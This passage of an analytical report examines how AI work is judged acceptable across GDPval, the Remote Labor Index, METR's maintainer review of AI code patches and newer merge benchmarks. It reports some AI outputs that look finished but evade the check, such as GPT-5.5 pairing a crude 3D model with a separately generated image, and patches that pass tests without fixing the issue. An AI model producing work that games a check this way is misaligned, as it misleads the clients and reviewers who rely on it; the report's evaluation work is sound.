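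The second experts may also have been less independent than the first. One category was for disagreeing with the original grader, and another described the human's response as stronger. If the experts saw those descriptions, they knew the first verdict, and some may have been reluctant to contradict it. It is also unclear how much editing an "acceptable" output may need. An expert could reasonably use the word for a booking guide that the concierge can hand out at once, or for one whose screenshots need an hour's work.

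GPT-5 produced better work than the professional 39% of the time and usable work perhaps 80% of the time. Treating the win rate as an acceptance rate would therefore understate how often its work is usable by about half.

### When trying the AI first saves time

The difference between the two rates has a large effect on how much time AI appears to save. As in the earlier example of a one-hour task, the expert checks one attempt and starts again if it fails, but Patwardhan and colleagues also count the model's time:

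expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

M is the time the model takes, R is the time for review, w is the chance that the output is good enough, and H is the time the task takes by hand. The averages were 404 minutes by hand and 109 minutes for review. GPT-5 was 90 times faster than the professionals, so it took about 4.5 minutes. For w the researchers used its win rate of 39%:

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes

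Dividing 404 minutes by 360 gives a speed-up of 1.12, which saves 44 minutes on a job of nearly seven hours. OpenAI's announcement said the models were roughly 100 times faster and cheaper than experts, though OpenAI warned that this left out human oversight. Almost all of that advantage disappears once the calculation includes review and rework.

The expert breaks even when the expected time equals H, which happens at:

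w = (M + R) / H = 113.5 / 404 = 28%

If a model's win rate is below 28%, the expert would do better to start without AI. GPT-4o's win rate was 12.5%, and trying it first slowed the work, with a speed-up factor of 0.87.

The formula treats the graders' verdict as the user's. GPT-5 was only 11 points above the break-even rate, so if users accepted 11 points less of its work than the experts did, nothing would be left of the saving. Each point is worth about four minutes per task:

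| Share of outputs the user accepts | Expected time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 39% | 360 minutes | 1.12 |
| 34% | 380 minutes | 1.06 |
| 28% | 404 minutes | 1.00 |
| 20% | 437 minutes | 0.93 |

An 11-point gap is small compared with others in this benchmark. The automated grader's score for GPT-5 differed from the official score by 13 points, even though both were meant to measure the same preference.

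Users could just as easily accept more outputs than the experts. Someone who asks for a booking guide has no professional's guide to compare it with, so she may not notice that the AI left out a step. She may also accept work that is usable but second best. At an acceptance rate of 82%, the expected time is about 185 minutes and the speed-up is 2.2. User acceptance could fall from there by more than 50 points before the AI stopped saving time. The standard the experts applied therefore largely determines whether a small disagreement between experts and users matters.

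Several of the other inputs are uncertain too. The 109 minutes is how long experts took to grade a task for the first time, including learning what the request was about, which a user already knows. If she needed half as long, the speed-up at a 39% win rate would be 1.32 and the break-even rate about 15%. But she might check more carefully than a grader because her name will be on the work.

The length of the tasks is also uncertain, because the paper uses 404 minutes in the formula but elsewhere gives an average of 9.49 hours, or 569 minutes, for the same 220 tasks. With 569 minutes, the speed-up is 1.23 and the break-even rate is 20%.

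The averages also don't show that the models won less often on longer tasks, so they failed more often on the work that takes longest to redo. For example, if half the tasks took 108 minutes and half took 700, the average would still be 404 minutes. If the model won 48% of the short tasks and 30% of the long ones, its average win rate would still be 39%. But the expected time would rise from 360 to 387 minutes, eliminating more than half of the saving.

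The researchers acknowledge that the formula also leaves out the cost of serious mistakes. Catastrophic outputs, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud, made up about 3% of GPT-5's losses, or roughly one in 55 of all its deliverables. Saving 44 minutes a task adds up to about 40 hours over 55 tasks. If the reviewer missed the one catastrophic output and the firm spent more than 40 hours putting it right, the firm would have been better off without the AI.

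### Shorter prompts

The experts rated 89% of GDPval's public tasks as well specified and only 8% as underspecified. Colleagues and clients often specify their requests less fully, and part of a professional's job is to work out what they want.

To test how much the detail in the prompts mattered, Patwardhan and colleagues shortened them to an average of 42% of their original length, removing details such as where to find particular data in the attached files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. Experts graded GPT-5's work on the shorter prompts. It did worse, and had the most trouble working out the missing context. The test used an earlier version of the task set, so the difference between its results and the main scores doesn't measure the size of the effect.

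The direction of the result still matters for the time calculation, because the formula leaves out the time a user spends writing a complete request. If the golf club's concierge spent 45 minutes setting out the steps, collecting screenshots and describing the format, that would cancel the 44 minutes GPT-5 saved. With a shorter request, she would spend less time writing but get worse work back.

Even the shorter prompts probably understate how hard it is to work from a vague request, because much of what they left out was still in the attached files. A user's own knowledge, such as which members complain about their rooms, may not be in any file. GPT-5 also had only one attempt, so it could not make up for a vague request by showing a draft and revising it. OpenAI gives the example of a lawyer who has to talk to a client before deciding that a legal brief is the right thing to write. An expert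 who grades the brief cannot tell whether the client needed one.

### Scores since 2025

The original results are well out of date. Arora's *GDPVAL* (2025) discusses a score of 70.9% in December 2025, when OpenAI's newest model was GPT-5.2. The later conference poster lists the top model at roughly 74%, counting wins and ties. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 84.9% on the same measure for GPT-5.5, compared with 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

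With an acceptance rate of 84.9% and all other times unchanged, the formula gives a speed-up of 2.3. At that level, a gap of a few points between experts and users no longer affects whether AI saves time, and review becomes the main constraint. Even if users accepted every output, the speed-up would be only 404 / 113.5 = 3.6, because checking each one would take 109 minutes. Users who skipped the check would have no way to catch bad outputs. The re-rating covered only GPT-5, so its figures for bad and catastrophic losses may not hold for newer models, which have fewer losses and may lose for different reasons.

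When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its tables of professional benchmarks in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* no longer included GDPval.

### The cost of experts and the move to model judges

Each expert comparison took over an hour, and OpenAI paid at least $40 an hour, so the 1,980 comparisons for one model cost at least $79,000. The 220 professional deliverables were worth about the same in total, at the paper's average of $361 each. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* calls the process prohibitively expensive for anyone without OpenAI's resources.

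*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, tested LLM judges on four sets of answers that experts had already graded. In several cases, a judge with a single scoring guide was at least as accurate as non-expert human graders, for less than a thousandth of the cost. These judges scored one answer at a time, which is closer to an acceptance judgement than GDPval's rankings are. But matching non-experts is a modest achievement when the task is a legal brief or a nursing care plan, and the RAND team still treats expert graders as the gold standard.

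Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs the most regularly updated version of GDPval, called GDPval-AA, which uses LLM judges instead of human graders. The judges compare different models' deliverables on the 220 public tasks. Artificial Analysis converts the results into Elo ratings, in which the gap between two ratings gives the expected share of wins. The only judge in the first version was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2* describes a June 2026 revision that introduced three judges and set the scale so that the professionals' own deliverables scored about 1000.

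The scale has since changed again. Version 2.1, described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, uses a panel of judges and a new fixed point that sets the Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. GDPval-AA is also no longer one of the nine tests in the company's main index. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first at 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full at 1857 and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856. The margins of error are about 25 points, so the three are effectively tied.

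On the usual Elo formula, a lead of 266 points means that the judges would prefer Claude's work to DeepSeek's about 82% of the time. This helps a buyer choose between the two models, but it doesn't show how much of either model's work is usable, because both could be producing excellent files or poor ones. The original GDPval at least compared AI work with a professional's, and the second round of grading gave a rough idea of how many losing files were fit for use. To add this information to the current ratings, Artificial Analysis would need experts or users to judge a sample of the files one at a time.

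## The reasonable client standard in the Remote Labor Index

As in GDPval, evaluators in the Remote Labor Index compare an AI's deliverable with a professional's, but they also decide whether a client would accept the AI's work. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, and the data company Scale AI released the benchmark in October 2025. Its 240 freelance projects include redesigning an engagement ring, animating an advertisement for a tree-care firm and building a browser game (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). Each project has a written brief, the files needed for the work and the professional's deliverable.

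Most of the projects came from freelancers on Upwork, who sold the team samples of past work for an average of $41 each. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200. Clients had paid for most of the projects, so most were work that someone had wanted. But the freelancers supplied the briefs, the team put them into a standard format, and the clients took no part in judging the AI's versions.

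### How evaluators reach a verdict

Evaluators give the AI's version one of three ratings. In paraphrase, they are:

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Satisfies the brief less well than the professional's version, or is much lower in quality, so a reasonable client would not accept it |
| 2 | Satisfies the brief as well as the professional's version, and a reasonable client would accept it |
| 3 | As 2, and better overall than the professional's version |

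Mazeika and colleagues call the share of projects rated 2 or 3 the automation rate. It is an acceptance rate, but the ratings combine whether a client would accept the work with whether it is as good as the professional's, and these can differ. A logo may be slightly worse than the professional's and still good enough for the client to use, so neither a 1 nor a 2 describes it properly. Such cases may be common, since experts in GDPval called about half of GPT-5's losing deliverables acceptable but subpar. If evaluators in the Remote Labor Index rate such work 1, the automation rate understates how much of it clients would accept.

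The team first tried detailed checklists, but a design could meet every item and still look amateurish, so evaluators assess the work as a whole. They watch training videos and learn to judge as a reasonable client would, not by their own taste. They also learn to allow a "zone of acceptable error", which means they must forgive a small flaw in the AI's version if the professional's has a similar one. They know which version is the AI's, and the training covers typical AI failings such as garbled text in images.

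It is less clear who the evaluators are. Mazeika and colleagues call them trained workers and subject experts, while Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the public leaderboard, calls them trained experts. Neither source gives the number of evaluators or states whether an architect judged the floor plans. Evaluators had up to 20 minutes for each project and took 11.4 minutes on average.

Three evaluators judge each deliverable independently, and the majority decides. An appendix mentions two or three evaluations per project, so the third evaluator may sometimes have voted only to break a tie.

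In the original tests, the team also rechecked every deliverable that evaluators had accepted. To check for wrong rejections, two of the researchers judged one AI deliverable from each of 50 random projects, and found none that evaluators had wrongly rejected. Because the sample was small, the true share of wrong rejections could still be as high as 5.8%. The best system, an AI agent called Manus, had an acceptance rate of 2.5%, which wrong rejections on that scale would raise to about 8%.

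### What 94.4% agreement means

Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, which they describe as high reliability. They revised the instructions and checked the evaluators' work until agreement on a random subset of projects reached at least 85%. With the final instructions, evaluators reached 94.4%. Mazeika and colleagues don't give a formula for agreement. Scale Labs attributes the figure to a majority vote of three evaluators, but a vote resolves disagreements without measuring them, so it is still unclear how agreement was calculated.

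The reported agreement of 94.4% probably means that two evaluators gave the same verdict on that share of deliverables. If each evaluator accepted 2.5% of deliverables at random, both would reject 0.975 × 0.975 = 95.06% and both would accept 0.025 × 0.025 = 0.06%. They would therefore agree on 95.1% of deliverables, slightly more than the reported figure.

The level of agreement expected by chance depends on what the 94.4% measures. If it is how often all three evaluators agreed, chance would produce 92.7%, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.23. If it is how often one evaluator agreed with the majority, chance would produce 97.6%. A program that rejected all of Manus's projects without opening them would match the final verdict on 97.5% of them.

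The first comparison, which implies that the evaluators agreed less often than they would by chance, can't be quite right. Two evaluators who each accept 2.5% of deliverables can disagree on at most 5% of them, but agreement of 94.4% means they disagreed on 5.6%. Individual evaluators must therefore have accepted at least 2.8% on average. This is quite possible, because the 2.5% is the rate after the vote and the recheck, and the vote removes any deliverable that only one evaluator accepted.

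How good the agreement was depends heavily on that unpublished individual rate. The following table assumes that two evaluators have the same acceptance rate and agree on 94.4% of deliverables:

| Each evaluator accepts | Both accept | Chance that the second accepts what the first accepted | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.2% | 7% | 0.04 |
| 4% | 1.2% | 30% | 0.27 |
| 5% | 2.2% | 44% | 0.41 |
| 10% | 7.2% | 72% | 0.69 |

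The last row is unlikely. If two evaluators both accepted 7.2% of deliverables, the majority would have accepted at least that many, and the recheck would have had to overturn most of them to bring the rate down to 2.5%. Unless the recheck overturned that many, kappa was probably no higher than about 0.45.

Most of the AI work was easy to reject. Of the deliverables, 17.6% had corrupted files and 35.7% were incomplete, including videos that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. Evaluators had good reason to agree that such work failed. But the 94.4% agreement rate comes mostly from these cases, so it is little guide to whether two evaluators would agree about a deliverable that was nearly good enough.

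Evaluators also compared pairs of AI deliverables, choosing one of three answers: the first is better, the second is better, or neither. They agreed 56.9% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance if each answer were equally likely. That is about 36% of the possible agreement beyond chance. Mazeika and colleagues report a chance figure for this result but not for the 94.4%.

Knowing how many deliverables received zero, one, two and three votes for acceptance would resolve most of the uncertainty. From these counts, a reader could calculate the individual acceptance rate, kappa, and the chance that a second evaluator accepts what the first accepted. Separate counts for each model would also help, as would the number of acceptances the team overturned when it rechecked them.

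### From 2.5% to 41.3%

Evaluators' acceptance rates have risen steeply since the launch. In July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the rates were 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for its Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The previous record was 4.17%.

The newsletter Import AI (2026) gave Fable 5's rate as 16.1%, the first published figure. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, explains that US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 of the 240 projects. If Fable 5 had failed the other 22, its rate would have been 14.6%.

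Scale Labs gives no confidence interval for the automation rate, but luck in the choice of projects can't explain the rise. For Manus, 2.5% is 6 projects out of 240, with a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 5%. For Fable 5, 15.8% is 38 projects, with an interval of about 12% to 21%.

The newer models were tested under more favorable conditions, with up to 24 hours per project, a full set of professional software, and a budget of $50 ($150 for Fable 5), up from $30. A second AI agent, acting as a demanding client, also reviewed each deliverable and sent it back for changes. The Center for AI Safety found that this critic improved the results, so the rise reflects the setup as well as the models.

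*The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports a much larger jump, based on comparisons that Anthropic published in November. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, about twice the rate of Opus 5.5 (21.3%) and GPT-6 Astra (20.8%).

High agreement is much harder to reach by chance at these acceptance rates. Two evaluators who each accept 15.8% of outputs at random will agree 73.4% of the time, and two who accept 41.3% will agree only 51.5% of the time. Agreement of 94.4% would give a strong kappa at either rate, 0.79 at the lower and 0.88 at the higher. But the 94.4% figure dates from 2025, when few outputs were acceptable, and the Center for AI Safety's July update did not include a new one.

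Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as AI deliverables became more complex. Lower agreement would not necessarily be a problem. If evaluators agreed on only 85% of Fable 5.2's deliverables, kappa would still be 0.69, well above the kappa that the 2025 agreement figure likely corresponds to.

Verdicts also become harder to check. The team could recheck every accepted deliverable in 2025 because there were so few, but a single model with a 41.3% acceptance rate on 240 projects has 99 to recheck. Flaws are also less obvious. The Center for AI Safety calls Fable 5's ring much better than earlier attempts, but still unprofessional on closer examination because its prongs are crudely rounded. An evaluator with 20 minutes may not look closely enough to notice.

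The Center for AI Safety tried to build an LLM judge, adjusting it until it accepted about 3% of the work by four older models, close to the human rate of 3.3%. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, between two and three times the human rates. The match on the older models was weak evidence that it judged work as humans do, because a judge can get close to 3% by rejecting nearly everything. It did rank the models in nearly the same order as the human evaluators.

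One of GPT-5.5's deliverables suggests why the judge was too generous. The brief called for a 3D model of a bathroom and realistic images of it. GPT-5.5 built a crude, untextured model and made an attractive image separately with an image generator. Anyone who looks only at the image will miss this. A real client could miss it too until the builder opens the 3D file, so a trained evaluator who opens the file at once is a better judge than that client.

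### What a reasonable client leaves out

An evaluator can't know the actual client's taste. The bathroom project asks for three designs for the room and six furniture layouts for the apartment. Designers offer several options because they don't know which the client will prefer. An evaluator can check that the furniture fits, but can't tell which layout the client would choose, or whether the client would dislike all six.

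The AI could not ask for clarification, because its instructions included "Do not ask any questions." A freelancer who was unsure about the brief could write to the client, and the two might agree on a smaller job or a later deadline. The benchmark excludes work that depends on such exchanges, like tutoring, and work whose results take time to appear, like improving a website's search ranking. It therefore covers only projects that an outsider can judge immediately.

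The client also can't ask for a revision. If an otherwise good deliverable lacks an essential file, the project fails, though a real client might point out the omission and have the file a few minutes later. The AI critic in the July tests makes up for some of this, but it works from the same brief and has no more information about what the client wants. The professional's version may include changes that the client requested during the project but that aren't in the brief. Evaluators received notes on fewer than 20 projects, including some instructions to ignore such extra features.

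Price matters to real clients as well. In the original tests, an AI deliverable cost $2.34 to produce on average, while the professionals' work cost $633. A café owner who would never pay $200 for the AI's logo might happily use it for $2. The evaluators can't record this, because they judge whether the client would accept the logo as the work originally commissioned. The study calculates how much money AI could save, but counts savings only on projects where the AI's version passes. Other clients might refuse AI work at any price, and the benchmark doesn't capture that either.

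Counting projects also gives a small job the same weight as a large one. Manus successfully completed 2.5% of the projects, but these were worth only $1,720 of the $143,991 total, or 1.2%.

### The case for a standardised client

Even so, the original clients would be a poor choice for comparing models. The person who ordered the ring already has one, and may not remember what the brief left open. Some clients are also much stricter than others, so a model's score would depend on which ones responded. The clients would also have to judge every new model for years.

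Evaluators judge every model by what the same imagined client would accept, and the professional's deliverable makes that standard fairly concrete. Workers in the manager survey had to imagine what a manager would accept, whereas these evaluators can look at work that, in most cases, a client paid for. If the evaluators are all too harsh about graphic design, every model's rate will be too low, but the comparison between models can still be sound. The benchmark is therefore stronger evidence that Fable 5 outperformed Opus 4.8 than that clients would accept 15.8% of Fable 5's work.

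The projects must stay the same for results to be comparable over time, but real clients' requests change. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds that requests involving AI have spread to more types of project and that clients now bundle tasks differently. A set of projects collected by October 2025 will resemble current demand less each year.

An organisation can avoid the imagined client by testing AI on work that it needs. Epoch AI, a research group, gave models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards it expects of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports an average score of 65% for the two leading models in October. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models,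 including Fable 5.2, met the employee standard.

Epoch's tasks and scoring differ too much from those of the Remote Labor Index to show how much stricter a real client is than an imagined one. Epoch's staff designed the test and judged the results, so they were not outside users. But they knew what the work was for, which the freelance evaluators had to guess. Another organisation would have to repeat the exercise with its own tasks, and the two sets of scores would not be comparable.

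## Software maintainers deciding whether they would merge AI code

The maintainers who run an open-source software project routinely accept or refuse other people's work. Someone who wants to fix a bug submits a patch, which is a set of changes to the project's code. A maintainer reads the patch and either asks for changes or merges it into the project's official code.

AI developers usually measure coding ability with automated tests, which are short programs that run part of the code and check that it gives the expected result. To compare these tests with maintainers' judgment, METR (2026) asked four maintainers whether they would merge AI patches, most of which had already passed such tests. After METR adjusted for the maintainers' own inconsistency, their acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the automated score.

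### What the tests can miss

The patches were attempts to resolve issues from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug reports and requests from 12 Python software projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the scoring. The AI gets the issue and the old code but not the tests, and its patch counts as correct only if every test passes. The projects resolved these issues long ago, and the tests check for the same result as the human fix. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed, while others already pass and should still pass afterwards, which shows that the patch has not broken anything else.

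Tests like these can fail a good patch. OpenAI had engineers audit 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the description for 59.4% of them. In one case the tests required a function name that the human author had chosen but the issue did not mention, so a working fix that used any other name would fail.

A bad patch can also pass the tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of the newer SWE-bench Pro, estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. For 9.4% of all tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests covered too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix could pass.

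Even perfect tests would leave out much of what a maintainer cares about. A patch can work and still be hard to read, ignore the project's conventions or make later changes harder.

### How METR ran the reviews

Two of the maintainers work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation generator Sphinx, and one on the testing tool pytest. Together, these projects account for 95 of the 500 issues. The AI patches came from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5, all released between mid-2024 and September 2025.

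The maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches. METR's counts for the five models add up to 265 patches that passed the tests, and the other 31 match the number of failed patches that maintainers reviewed as a separate check. For the main results, METR assumed maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests.

METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had merged years earlier. It told the maintainers that some patches came from people, but not which ones. The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, where these projects normally review code. They accepted each patch or asked for changes, and gave a main reason if they did not accept it. They also estimated each patch's progress towards being mergeable, from 0 to 100%.

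In METR's *Research Update* (2025), the group's own staff judged whether AI patches were mergeable, covering 18 tasks and one model. The 2026 study is a large improvement in both size and choice of evaluator.

### The gap and the reasons for it

METR gives the average gap as 34.9 points before its adjustment and 24.2 points after. The adjustment divides the maintainers' acceptance rate by 0.68, for reasons explained below. If A is the average automated score and R is the maintainers' unadjusted acceptance rate, then:

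A − R = 34.9

A − R / 0.68 = 24.2

Solving these gives an automated score of about 58% and an acceptance rate of about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. On these figures, maintainers would not merge about 61% of the patches that passed the tests, or about 42% after adjustment. METR's summary puts the adjusted share at roughly half.

Maintainers could give three main reasons for refusing a patch that had passed:

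- **Core functionality:** it did not properly fix the issue, or it contained bugs.
- **Damage elsewhere:** it broke other code in the project.
- **Code quality:** it was long-winded, for example, or did not follow the project's standards.

In the first two cases, the tests gave the wrong result for something they were meant to measure, and better tests could in principle have caught the fault. But the tests were never meant to measure code quality.

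The reasons patches failed varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without fixing the issue. Opus 4 had almost the same acceptance rate as 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its failures were due to code quality alone and fewer were due to failed tests. The acceptance rate alone doesn't show that improvement. GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

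The adjusted gap also varied by project, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. The pytest gap may reflect the project's high standards or one strict reviewer, but the study can't distinguish between these explanations because only one maintainer reviewed pytest's patches. METR divided scikit-learn's patches between two maintainers, so the study didn't measure how often they would agree about the same patch either.

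### The human patches that maintainers refused

The human patches provide a different kind of reliability check. The projects had merged all 47, but METR's maintainers accepted only 32 (68%). This figure is not comparable to the 71% agreement among GDPval's experts, because every patch in METR's check had the same original verdict.

Nobody can calculate Cohen's kappa from METR's check because it included only human patches that the projects had accepted. The check measured how often maintainers refused those patches, but not how often they would have accepted patches that the projects had refused. METR could have measured that by also submitting rejected human patches.

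Most of the refused human patches seem to have been close to acceptable. Maintainers rated the average progress of the human patches at about 90%, and rated about 85% of them (40 patches) at 80% or more. They accepted only 32, so at least 8 of the 15 they refused had a rating of 80% or more. METR concludes that the last part of getting a patch ready to merge is partly a matter of personal judgement.

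That explanation fits the near misses better than it fits the other seven or so patches, which maintainers rated below 80% even though a project had merged them. Perhaps standards have risen since, the original reviewer made a mistake, or the new reviewer lacked context from the original discussion.

### Correcting for inconsistency

METR uses the 68% as a ceiling. If maintainers accept only 68% of patches known to be good, then a model whose patches they accept 34% of the time has done half as well as it could have:

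34% / 68% = 50%

The reasoning behind the division is that a patch has to be good and the maintainer has to recognise that it is:

acceptance rate = share of good patches × chance that a maintainer accepts a good patch

Dividing by that chance gives the share of AI patches that are good only if all the human patches were good, maintainers are just as likely to accept a good AI patch as a good human one, and they never accept a bad patch.

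The last assumption is probably false, since reviewers who mistakenly reject good work presumably also accept some bad work. They accepted 39% of all patches that passed the tests. If they accepted 10% of the bad ones, the share of passing patches that are good would be (0.39 − 0.10) / (0.68 − 0.10), or about 50%, instead of 58%. The gap between the tests and the maintainers would then be about 28 points instead of 24.

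Inconsistency may also affect AI patches more than human ones. Reviewers are most likely to waver on borderline work, and the human patches had gone through full review before the projects merged them. If good AI patches are often borderline, maintainers might accept, say, 50% of them instead of 68%. The adjusted acceptance rate would then be 45% and the gap about 12 points.

As in GDPval, the blinding was imperfect. METR acknowledges that maintainers may have recognised human patches already in their project. That would make them more likely to accept those patches, so the 68% could be too high and the corrected AI rate too low.

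Sampling error matters too. With 32 acceptances out of 47, the 95% confidence interval for the human rate runs from about 54% to 80%, and METR's error margins leave this out. The table shows its effect:

| Acceptance rate for human patches | Adjusted rate for AI patches | Gap from the automated score |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 28% | 29 points |
| 68% | 33% | 24 points |
| 54% | 42% | 16 points |
| 39% | 58% | None |

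The gap would disappear only if maintainers accepted just 39% of good human patches, which is well outside the interval. The correction therefore makes the size of the gap uncertain, but is unlikely to have created the gap.

Another uncertainty is the assumption that maintainers would refuse every patch that failed the tests. METR's check supports this assumption, since maintainers found a wrongly failed patch for only 1 of 27 issues, but METR did not choose those patches at random. OpenAI's audit suggests that wrongly failed patches are more common, because the 59.4% of 138 problems it flagged make up about 16% of the whole benchmark. In an extreme case, every AI patch for those problems would have failed the tests and maintainers would have accepted 39% of them, the same share as for patches that passed. The adjusted acceptance rate would then rise to about 43%, and the gap would still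 be about 15 points.

### A looser threshold

Maintainers in this study refused a patch by requesting changes, which could range from renaming a variable to starting again. METR therefore repeated the analysis with a lower threshold, passing any patch that the maintainer rated more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. This threshold is closer to "acceptable without major revision" than a decision to merge the patch unchanged.

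METR describes the results as very similar, though its unadjusted figures suggest that the gap between tests and maintainers narrowed somewhat, from 34.9 points to 23.8, when patches needing only a few small edits were also counted as acceptable. About 85% of the human patches met this lower threshold. Dividing the AI patches' acceptance rate by that figure leaves a gap of roughly 18 points, compared with 24 for the merge decision. Fussiness over final details therefore explains less than half of the gap. Maintainers judged that about 41% of the AI patches that passed the tests needed more than a few small edits before they could be merged.

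As in the manager survey, changing the standard has a much larger effect when researchers convert scores into task lengths. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve half of the issues that take a person about 50 minutes when automated tests decided what counted as solved, but that length fell to 8 minutes when maintainers decided. METR warns that both figures are rough because most of the issues are of similar length.

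### How close the maintainers are to real recipients

Of the evaluators discussed so far, these maintainers are the closest to being users. The workers in the manager survey imagined a manager and the freelance evaluators imagined a client, but a maintainer of pytest would have to deal with the problems a bad patch to pytest caused. She knows which conventions matter there and which parts of the code break easily. But the patch also affects whoever reported the bug, who may badly want it fixed and care very little about how tidy the fix is.

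The maintainers' decisions were hypothetical. METR loaded the patches into private copies of the old code, for issues the projects had settled long before, so no accepted patch would reach users. METR paid the maintainers by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated the reviews highly. This encouraged careful work, but it may also have encouraged fault-finding, since a review with several objections looks more thorough than a bare approval.

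The old code also prevented METR from running the tools that normally test each patch and check its style, so the maintainers had to rely on METR's statement that a patch had passed the tests. METR told them not to object if a patch lacked new tests, which real projects often require. This favoured the AI models, because METR had not asked them to write proper tests.

The models were at a strong disadvantage because they had no chance to revise their patches. Human contributors usually revise and resubmit after a maintainer comments, and the 47 human patches were the final versions from that process, while the AI patches were first attempts. For this reason, METR says that its results do not show a basic limit on what the models can do, and that better instructions might solve many of the quality problems. A follow-up study could give each maintainer's comments to the AI and record how many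 rounds of revision and how many minutes of the maintainer's time each merge took.

Seeing several attempts at the same issue could have distorted the results by making the maintainers stricter or more lenient over time, but METR found no sign that their acceptance rate changed from one batch to the next.

### Whether the gap was growing

After adjustment, automated scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than maintainer acceptance, with a standard error of 5.5 points. METR calls this difference only suggestive, and it could easily be due to chance. When METR left out GPT-5, which was not the leading model on this benchmark when it was released, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. At scikit-learn, maintainer acceptance rose faster than the automated score.

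The data cannot show that maintainer acceptance had stopped improving since early 2025, or how fast it was improving. Some readers concluded that it had not improved at all, because a flat line predicted the acceptance rate of a left-out model better than a rising one did. That test is weak with only five models, and leaving out the oldest or newest forces a sloping line to extrapolate, which puts it at a disadvantage. The five also mix mid-range models with flagships, and the acceptance rate does not capture improvements such as Opus 4's.

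### Merge criteria for newer models

The newest model in METR's study is more than a year old. The closest evidence on later models comes from benchmarks in which maintainers write down in advance what would make them reject a patch, and a program applies their criteria.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that tests whether maintainers would merge AI code. It comes from Cognition, which sells an AI coding agent. More than 20 open-source developers spent over 40 hours on each task. They divided their criteria into blockers, which would stop a merge, and less important measures of quality. Automated tests check some criteria and an LLM judge checks others.

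One task asks for a new function that prints warnings, to be used wherever the program issues a warning. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. Users would see exactly the same text, and the patch would pass an ordinary test. The patch still fails the maintainer's criteria for merging, because if someone later changes where warnings go, the remaining lines will still go to the old place.

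Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October with harder tasks, scores Claude Opus 5.5 at 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra at 42.8%. These scores are not acceptance rates, because a patch that fails any blocker gets zero, while one that clears them all is scored on how many of the other criteria it meets. Since no patch can score above 100%, at least 45.5% of Opus 5.5's patches must have cleared every blocker, and the true share may be much higher.

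*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) tested models on 100 tasks from 87 projects, using blockers to represent problems that would make a maintainer refuse to merge the code. Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, but these scores include partial credit. On 80 of the tasks, no model earned full marks on every one of its five attempts.

The difference between these scores and METR's results doesn't measure progress, because these tasks are harder and the scoring differs. Pigott also adjusted every task until the reference solution scored exactly 100%, whereas METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. In 80% of its newer tasks, Cognition's team changed the project's merged code before using it as the reference, partly because reviewers kept finding faults in it. A model that submitted the original human patches might therefore do worse than expected on these benchmarks.

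Written criteria cover only the faults that a maintainer thought of beforehand. To find out how many faults these criteria miss, Cognition could ask the same maintainers to review a sample of the patches that cleared every blocker.

### What happens after a real merge

When a maintainer actually merges a patch, researchers can track what happens to it. One sign of trouble is a revert, a later change that undoes an earlier one. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged changes per engineer.

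Output per developer doubled, and by the end the company labelled about 90% of changes as AI-authored. Reverts fell slightly as a share of all changes. The researchers estimate that, at the level of AI use reached in April 2026, reverts per developer had grown by a factor of 1.4 and all changes by a factor of 1.8, which would mean the share of reverts had fallen by about a fifth.

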